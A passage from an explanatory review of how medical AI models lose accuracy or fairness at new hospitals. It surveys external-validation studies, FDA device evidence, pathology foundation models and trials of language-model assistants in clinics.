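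Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. They compared the gap in Boston with the gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic:

- In five combinations, the correlation was negative, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
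- In three, it was positive but below 0.5.
- In the remaining eight, it was stronger. The correlation reached 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age.

A network trained at Stanford shows how a gap can appear. At Stanford, it wrongly gave the all-clear to men and women at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The change of hospital made the network worse for everyone, but mostly for women:

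new gap = old gap + (change for women − change for men)

A developer who wants a model to be fair elsewhere usually has to choose it using only local data. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules, after excluding networks with a much lower AUROC than the best one. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest local gap, on average across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic. Among the training methods, the one that used a second network had the smallest average gaps elsewhere.

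This evidence for the rule is useful but limited. Only MIMIC-CXR (from Boston) and CheXpert (from Stanford) record race, so every external test of racial fairness used Stanford patients. The "no finding" label applied to 39.8% of the Boston images and 10.0% of the Stanford ones, so the hospitals differed in their patients, their labelling or both. The rule also makes no sense for a disease that group membership really helps to predict. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer, and warn that forcing equal error rates can make a model worse for every group.

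### Newer models that learn from images and text

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports, and so need fewer hand-labelled cases, but their error rates still differ between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one such model on MIMIC-CXR. The model's underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that gaps in such models can be larger for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women.

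Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, so differences in prevalence may still explain part of the gap. Ulichney and Coston add that selective labels can hide poor accuracy in groups that doctors rarely test.

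## How often do medical models lose accuracy elsewhere, and by how much?

Most published radiology models score lower on outside data than on their developers' own cases. In a review of 86 models, about half lost little or no accuracy and about a quarter lost a lot. Distributional shift can cause this gap, but so can overfitting, leaked test cases and small samples. Many models are never tested on outside data, and the public files on devices cleared for sale in the United States seldom show how well the devices work in a new hospital. Some of the best evidence of success comes from breast cancer screening.

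### How many radiology models score lower elsewhere?

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested 86 image-only deep-learning models on outside images. The table sorts the models by how far their scores fell on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Change from internal to external score | Models | Share |
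|---|---|---|
| No decrease | 16 | 19% |
| Decrease of less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Decrease of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Decrease of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

The studies used different measures of accuracy, so the same decrease can mean different things. When a model's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the share of patient pairs (one with the condition and one without) that it ranks wrongly doubles from 10% to 20%.

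Yu and colleagues found that 70 of the 86 scores decreased at another hospital. If moving made no difference, random variation would still lower about half of them, or 43, so 70 is far too many for chance alone. They looked for study features associated with a larger loss and found none, so a hospital can't use the review to predict which models will do badly there.

### How much the loss varies

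Later reviews also find both small and large losses. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies from January 2022 to June 2025 that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI scans both internally and externally. Only six met their criteria, and the median loss of AUROC was about 0.03.

Specificity rose on external data in two of the six studies in the review's table, although the review describes external performance as consistently lower. One of the two studies tested a model that distinguished Covid-19 from influenza and normal lungs on chest CT. Its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%, its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4%, and its AUROC barely changed. A shift in the model's scores relative to a fixed threshold would produce this pattern.

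The largest loss was in a model for detecting neck fractures that had won a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. Harper and colleagues tested it on older trauma patients. Sensitivity was 85% in the competition data and 86% in the new patients, but specificity fell from 94% to 70%. *SpineMAE*, which compares several fracture models, reports that AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85. The model was worse at ranking the new patients, so changing the threshold could not have fully restored its accuracy.

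The steady sensitivity is only partly reassuring, because the model counts a patient as positive if it flags any of the seven vertebrae in the neck. In the new patients, it flagged 86% of people with a fracture but only 58.3% of broken vertebrae. It correctly cleared 94% of unbroken vertebrae. If its errors at the seven vertebrae were independent, it would clear only 0.94⁷ = 65% of patients without a fracture, close to the reported 70%. The competition data has no matching figures for single vertebrae, so the model may have been this weak on them from the start.

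The size of the fall in specificity is also uncertain. Suleman and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias because it compared 50 patients with fractures to 50 without. If these patients were the external test group, the true specificity could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, though even 81% is well below 94%.

Another fracture detector did well on varied equipment. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested it on 328 patients from the United States and France, using scanners from five manufacturers. Sensitivity was 90.3% and specificity 91.9%. The two products can't be ranked because the patients differed from Harper's, but the result suggests that it is possible to detect neck fractures reliably across hospitals.

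The size of the loss may also depend on the type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists internal and external results for models that detect Parkinson's disease from several types. Several models based on brain scans or brain waves did almost as well externally as internally. A handwriting model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% internally to between 38% and 65% on people who wrote in a language missing from its training data (guessing would score 50%). One speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on external recordings. A new language changes the sounds and letters that such models receive, so a large loss is unsurprising.

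A single external test can also make a model look better than it is. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a model by Shi and colleagues that had an AUROC of 0.85 internally and 0.80 in a first external test. When de Reus and colleagues tested it independently in several countries, the AUROC was 0.63.

### Other reasons for a gap

An overfitted model loses accuracy on new cases even at the hospital where it was built. *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture* reviewed models that predict whether a broken bone will heal slowly or not at all. The average AUROC was 0.88 on the cases used to build the models and 0.72 in internal validation. The validation average is very uncertain (0.41 to 0.90) and the two averages cover different sets of models, but overfitting probably explains much of the difference.

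Leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into training, for example because the same image is in both sets. Suppose a model is right for 80% of new patients at every hospital. If a fifth of its internal test images were also in the training set and it has memorised them, its internal score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%

The model then appears to lose four percentage points at the next hospital, although the patients there are no harder. Leakage can also hide a loss if the external set contains the duplicates. This could have happened with the Covid-19 model whose supposedly external images included its training data. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an external score is higher than the internal one, because leakage or an unrepresentative set of cases may explain the difference.

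Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes an example of the second problem from their review: a public set of breast ultrasound images used as an external test contained very straightforward cases.

Outside collections are often smaller than the developers' own, so their scores are less precise. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.85 everywhere, and a hospital tests it on 50 patients with the disease and 50 without. The standard error is about 0.04, so 95% of such tests would give a result between about 0.77 and 0.93. If the internal score were exact, about one test in ten would still show a drop of 0.05 or more by chance, and about one in 200 would show a drop of 0.10 or more. In tests of this size, chance could therefore explain some of the moderate losses in the review of 86 models, but few of the largest.

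Labeling cases differently can raise or lower a model's score, as the tests of the sepsis alarm showed. Selective publication can also distort the reported losses in either direction. Developers may not publish disappointing external tests, which would make losses look smaller than they are. Independent researchers may find a dramatic failure easier to publish than an unremarkable success, which would make losses look larger. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many tests went unpublished.

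### Why some reviews find no loss

Some reviews report a higher average score in external tests than in internal ones. This can happen even if every model does worse in external tests, because the two averages may cover different sets of models.

Suppose five weak models have an internal AUROC of 0.70 and five strong ones have 0.90. Only the strong models are tested externally, and each scores 0.85. The average internal score across all ten models is 0.80, and the average external score across the five tested is 0.85, although each of those five lost 0.05.

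Like the review of fracture healing, reviews of knee osteoarthritis, ulcerative colitis and trigeminal neuralgia (a condition that causes severe facial pain) compare averages in this way. The table gives their average or median AUROCs.

| What the models predict | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening of knee osteoarthritis | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Slow or failed healing of a fracture | 0.72 | 0.81 |
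| Course of ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Return of trigeminal neuralgia after surgery | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Only six of the 30 studies in *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* tested their models both internally and externally. The external figure in *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* comes from two studies. Yu and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it pairs each model's external score with its internal score.

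A test described as external may also not be fully independent. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* found five studies that held out one centre of a research project for testing. The reviewers did not count these tests as independent because the project's centres shared protocols and quality control.

### How many models get an outside test?

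Estimates of how often medical models lose accuracy elsewhere, and by how much, depend heavily on which studies a review includes. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covered 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 and found that 77 (14%) reported external validation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in 18.8% of 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. None of the 213 reported how much accuracy the model lost when images were noisier, lower in resolution or from a different source.

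By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* found external validation in 69 studies (75.8% of those it reviewed). The two reviews had different inclusion criteria, so the higher figure doesn't mean that practice improved. In narrower fields, the share was often between a quarter and a half. It was nine of 33 studies for knee osteoarthritis, six of 23 for bleeding during surgery, and seven of 15 in *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT*.

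The 24% rate of large losses applies only to models that were tested externally. Untested models could do better or worse. Developers who expect a poor result have a reason to avoid an external test, but many others may have no access to another hospital's data.

### What is known about devices on the market?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, with a summary of the evidence for many of them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. About 97% had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't always require a test on patients.

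*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 903 devices to see which ones manufacturers later recalled.

| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not specified | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

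Few of the 505 reported studies were known to have a demanding design. Only 41 were prospective studies without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials. Another 193 used past cases, and the documents did not give the design of the remaining 259. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that summaries for only 127 of 691 devices gave the study sites, and the median among those was four sites.

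Testing at several sites has become more common. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract details from 1,227 FDA summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective testing stayed near 10%. The model's answers about multiple sites matched those of human readers in 86% of 130 summaries. Testing at more sites is more likely to reveal a problem with a particular scanner or group of patients, but only if some of those sites supplied no training data.

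Tests of whether devices help patients are much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials not linked there.

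### Do recalls show how often models fail?

Recalls are uncommon, but many come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recall events among 950 devices, involving 60 of them. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the 182 events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and specialty.

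The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is weaker in the analysis by Ren and colleagues, which adjusted for more device features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlap widely. The difference by hardware was larger, with manufacturers recalling 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software sold alone.

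These rates don't measure distributional shift. A recall may concern a faulty component, and a manufacturer can correct software with an update that nobody labels a recall. A hospital might never notice that a model has lost accuracy there. In Ren and colleagues' study, the most common problem among recalled devices involved how people used them. The researchers suggest such problems may arise when a hospital uses a device in a setting unlike the original one, but the recall data don't show how often this happened.

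### Success in breast cancer screening

AI has done well in large screening programmes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and in PRAIM they could choose whether to use AI support.

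| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalled but no cancer found | 30.7 | 32.6 |

For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists using AI found about one more cancer and recalled about two fewer women without cancer. But because the radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the results. The Swedish MASAI trial, which avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI support, also found more cancers with AI.

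Both studies tested AI together with radiologists, who could catch some of its mistakes. Organised screening may also reduce distributional shift, since it repeats the same examination on women in a limited age range. Neither result shows that the AI was as accurate as it had been in development, because a model can lose some accuracy and still help radiologists find more cancers.

Google's mammography system did well on a large set of past cases but needed local changes before it could be used safely. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, Kelly and colleagues found a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. It also detected a quarter of interval cancers, those found between screening visits. The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without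 letting it affect care. They found a distributional shift and concluded that the threshold needed adjusting.

### Is serious dataset bias rare?

Of the 86 radiology models, 21 lost at least 0.10. If a loss of that size counts as serious, this is hard to reconcile with Branwen's doubt that dataset bias is common or severe. Some of the losses may come from overfitting, leakage or different labels, and no review has measured how many. Chance explains few of them unless the external tests were very small.

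His doubt that bias often makes a system useless is better supported. A model whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 still ranks patients far better than chance, and results as bad as the handwriting model's are unusual in these reviews. But an external test may not reveal a shortcut that exists at both hospitals, such as the chest drain, and the model would then appear in a review as one that lost no accuracy.

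## Do foundation models and language models escape the problem?

Training on very broad data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Foundation models for microscope slides still encode which hospital a slide came from, and diagnoses based on these models can depend on the hospital. Language models do very well on exam questions and published case reports, but they have helped much less when used by the public or clinic staff. Some of this gap comes from how people use the models, not from differences in the patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model assistant improved clinicians' notes without measurably improving patients' health.

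### Why broad training might help

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, developers train these models on up to millions of small image tiles cut from scanned slides, as *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes. The tiles are not labelled with diagnoses. The model learns to turn each tile into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar tiles have similar embeddings. A developer then needs only a small classifier and a modest number of labelled slides to detect a particular cancer.

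Broad training could help in two ways. If the training tiles come from many laboratories and scanners, fewer new patients will differ markedly from the training data. A single shortcut should also be less useful, because a tint that goes with cancer at one hospital may go with healthy tissue at another. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* predicts that such models will cope better with new stains and scanners than networks trained on everyday photographs. But it cites an independent benchmark in which their performance still varied appreciably from site to site.

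The argument about shortcuts is incomplete, because training without diagnoses does not penalize a model for relying on a laboratory's tint. The tint is one more difference between images that the model can learn. The developer then trains the classifier on a much smaller labelled collection, where the tint may well predict the disease.

### Do pathology models recognise the hospital?

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 tiles from five medical centres, covering five kinds of cancer, each in a different organ. Simple classifiers trained on the models' embeddings identified the correct centre for 93% to 99% of tiles, but the correct cancer for only 69% to 83%. A perfect score for cancer type may be impossible, because some tiles may not contain enough information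 to identify the organ.

The researchers also examined each tile's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the tiles with the most similar embeddings. They added up the results for all tiles and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If the average tile has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the centre does. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. Newer models did not always score higher. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, while the original Phikon scored 0.84.

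More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised index, where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data may also differ in design, so the correlation does not show how much of the improvement came from the data.

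### Does the hospital affect the diagnosis?

De Jong and colleagues tested whether a classifier would rely on the medical centre a tile came from. Their classifier gives each tile the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours caused each mistake. They looked at breast and colon cancer, for which they had tiles from all five centres. If the centre didn't matter, about a fifth of the neighbours that caused mistakes would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

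This shows that the centre can cause errors, but the task was artificial, since a pathologist already knows which organ a sample came from. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks, such as distinguishing benign from malignant skin tumours on whole slides. For each task, they took slides from two centres and varied how strongly the diagnosis was associated with the centre in the training data. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the diagnosis and the centre are unrelated and 1 when one centre supplied every slide with one diagnosis and the other centre supplied the rest. If both diagnoses and both centres are equally common, a V of 0.5 means that one centre supplied 75% of the slides with one diagnosis and 25% of those with the other.

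The number of training slides stayed the same, and in the test slides the diagnosis was always unrelated to the centre. Across the models and datasets, accuracy fell as V rose. The table gives balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%), averaged over the whole range of V, for one of the two methods of combining tiles into a slide.

| Foundation model | Skin tumours | Cancer in lymph nodes | Type of breast cancer | Type of lung cancer |
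|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| KEEP | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
| Virchow2 | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| UNI2 | 87.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Kaiko | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |

A model's average can be low because it used the centre as a shortcut or because it was poor at the task, so the scores are better for comparing models than for measuring the shortcut's effect. CONCH and KEEP, which learned from text as well as images, did best on breast and lung cancer. But KEEP did little better than guessing on lymph nodes, so learning from text did not protect models on every task. Virchow2 scored well below CONCH and KEEP on breast and lung cancer, despite its good robustness index in the earlier study.

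*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found that no model was robust everywhere. It also found that a shortcut did less damage to models whose embeddings reflected biology more strongly, so the embeddings can help predict which models a shortcut will harm.

Developers can reduce the hospital's influence on a model's embeddings after training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training raised the robustness index of every model tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37, and brought most of them close to 0.9. The test used PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Carretero and colleagues tried a simpler correction, ComBat, a statistical method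 that removes average differences between centres from the embeddings. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, method and dataset, and may have done so by removing information about the disease along with information about the centre.

### What exam questions and case reports leave out

Language models learn from so much text that few known diseases can be entirely new to them. But the exam questions and journal case reports that developers use to test these models are curated cases, which omit much of what happens in a clinic:

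- A real patient may mention a dozen things that have nothing to do with the illness. An exam writer includes few of them.
- An exam question supplies the facts needed to answer it. In a clinic, a test may be unavailable, or nobody may have written down an important symptom.
- Journals publish cases because they are instructive, so they rarely describe patients who turn out to be well.
- The writer has already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to report. In a clinic, somebody has to make those decisions before knowing the diagnosis.

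Some of these omissions concern the patients, and others concern how people use the model. A clinic's patients may be healthier than those in case reports or have different diseases, which is the kind of distributional shift described so far. But the model's input can also change when the patient does not. In an exam, the model receives a finished description and its answer is final. In practice, a person decides what to type, reads the reply and chooses whether to act on it. Training the model on a wider range of patients would not make that person describe the symptoms fully or pick out the right advice.

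### Exam questions without the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard collection, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers" without changing the patient descriptions. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

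| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The middle three models share a row because the paper's text and table disagree about which of them lost the most.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about the patient would do equally well on both versions, so the drop in scores suggests that the models rely partly on matching familiar patterns. This is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original version by picking the best option, even with low confidence, but the altered version requires enough confidence to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment offered. A model that tends to avoid "none" answers would score badly however good its medical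 knowledge. Doctors might score lower on the altered version too, but the study did not test any.

Of the six models in the study, the two built to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops in performance. All six are now old, and newer reasoning models may have even smaller drops.

### Difficult cases from a medical journal

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, addressed one of the omissions by making models decide what to ask. The Microsoft researchers used 304 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. A model or doctor began with two or three sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If the file did not include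 a requested test, this second model made up a result consistent with the rest of the case.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. The costs in the table are rounded.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
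|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,200 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,400 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,700 |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $3,000 |

The choice of questions can affect both the diagnosis and the cost, as in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 raised a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's questions included one about swallowing hand sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

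Memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores. The researchers held out the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the others.

The comparison with physicians is less informative. The physicians were generalists who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the researchers did not let them search the internet or consult colleagues. They also faced a distributional shift. A family doctor learns from experience that most sore throats are not serious, but the journal picks cases for their difficulty, so that experience could mislead a doctor here.

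For the same reason, the results can't show how MAI-DxO would perform in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. A system that looks hard for rare diseases could order many unnecessary tests among patients who mostly have colds.

### When members of the public use the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) kept the patients the same and changed only who used the model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each one. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants had to name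 conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

The models also tackled the scenarios alone. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
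| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

People who used a language model were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The first drop in the table occurred partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

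The second drop was at least as large for every model. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them relevant, and participants listed 1.33, 38.7% of them relevant. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

Testing the models more thoroughly without people would not have revealed the problem. The researchers tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions related to a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

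The study's participants were imagining an illness they had read about. People with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too worried to describe them well. Newer models have since replaced all three that the study tested. But those three already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given all the facts, so more medical knowledge would have made little difference. To do better, a newer model would have to get more information from its users and make clearer which of its suggestions matter most.

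### Routine visits in Nairobi

Trained staff might use a language model better than the public does. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

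A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies the rate fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

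Penda had to adapt both the tool and the way its staff worked. It put Kenyan guidelines into the model's instructions and stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have. Those changes dealt with differences between Penda's clinics and the settings that most medical writing describes. Other problems came from how clinicians used the tool. Some wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, which was too late for the advice to help. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those who couldn't see the warnings. The number fell after Penda coached its staff and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues.

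In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported a later trial of whether patients were better off when clinicians used AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

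| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Failures were more common with the tool in the raw figures, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear effect. Failures were also rarer than the researchers had expected, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

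As in the earlier study, reviewers who read the notes preferred those written with the tool. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

### Do better notes mean better care?

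A reviewer who sees only the notes can't know what the clinician failed to notice or write down. A language model can make a diagnosis and treatment plan fit the notes better even if the notes are wrong about the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by having a second person examine every patient.

The study covered 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. At each visit, a community health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Because of a labelling error, only 491 of the visits could be included in this comparison.

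The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Under the revised plans, fewer malaria tests would have come back negative, but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia would have, and the plans did not detect significantly more disease.

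The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Like the participants in the Oxford study, they could not reliably tell good suggestions from bad, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

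Incomplete notes were only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The result may not apply to Penda, where clinicians had more training and the tool had undergone months of local adjustment, but it makes the reviewers' ratings in Nairobi weaker evidence that patients there received better care.

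## Can training or adjustment make a model hold up elsewhere?

Adjusting a model can help a great deal if the adjustment matches the kind of shift. Data from even a modest number of local patients can be more useful than a large outside dataset. Researchers have had less success with training methods meant to make models work in hospitals outside the training data. In benchmark tests from 2020 and 2021, none of these methods consistently beat ordinary training, and the gains reported since 2025 are mostly small. Choosing the best model is also hard, because models with the same test score can behave very differently at a new hospital.

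### Correcting for prevalence

The simplest remedy requires no retraining. If a disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same, the hospital can convert each predicted risk p to odds, p / (1 − p), and multiply:

new odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a model trained on Mount Sinai data, in which 34.2% of patients had pneumonia, gives a patient a 50% risk, or odds of 1. Adjusting the prediction for the NIH, where the prevalence is 1.2%, means multiplying those odds by the ratio of the two prevalence odds. The new odds are 1 × (0.0121 / 0.520) = 0.023, a risk of 2.3%. The same adjustment lowers a prediction of 90% to 17%.

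The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prevalence odds by the strength of the evidence in the patient's features. In a pure prevalence shift, only the prevalence odds change.

Correcting predicted risks for prevalence is safest when the developers changed the prevalence themselves. In their study of suicide attempts, Xiong and colleagues kept every patient who had made an attempt and, for each one, randomly chose 20 who had not. The attempt rate in that sample is 1 in 21, far higher than among ordinary patients. But random selection does not change either group's features on average, so multiplying the odds would restore realistic risks.

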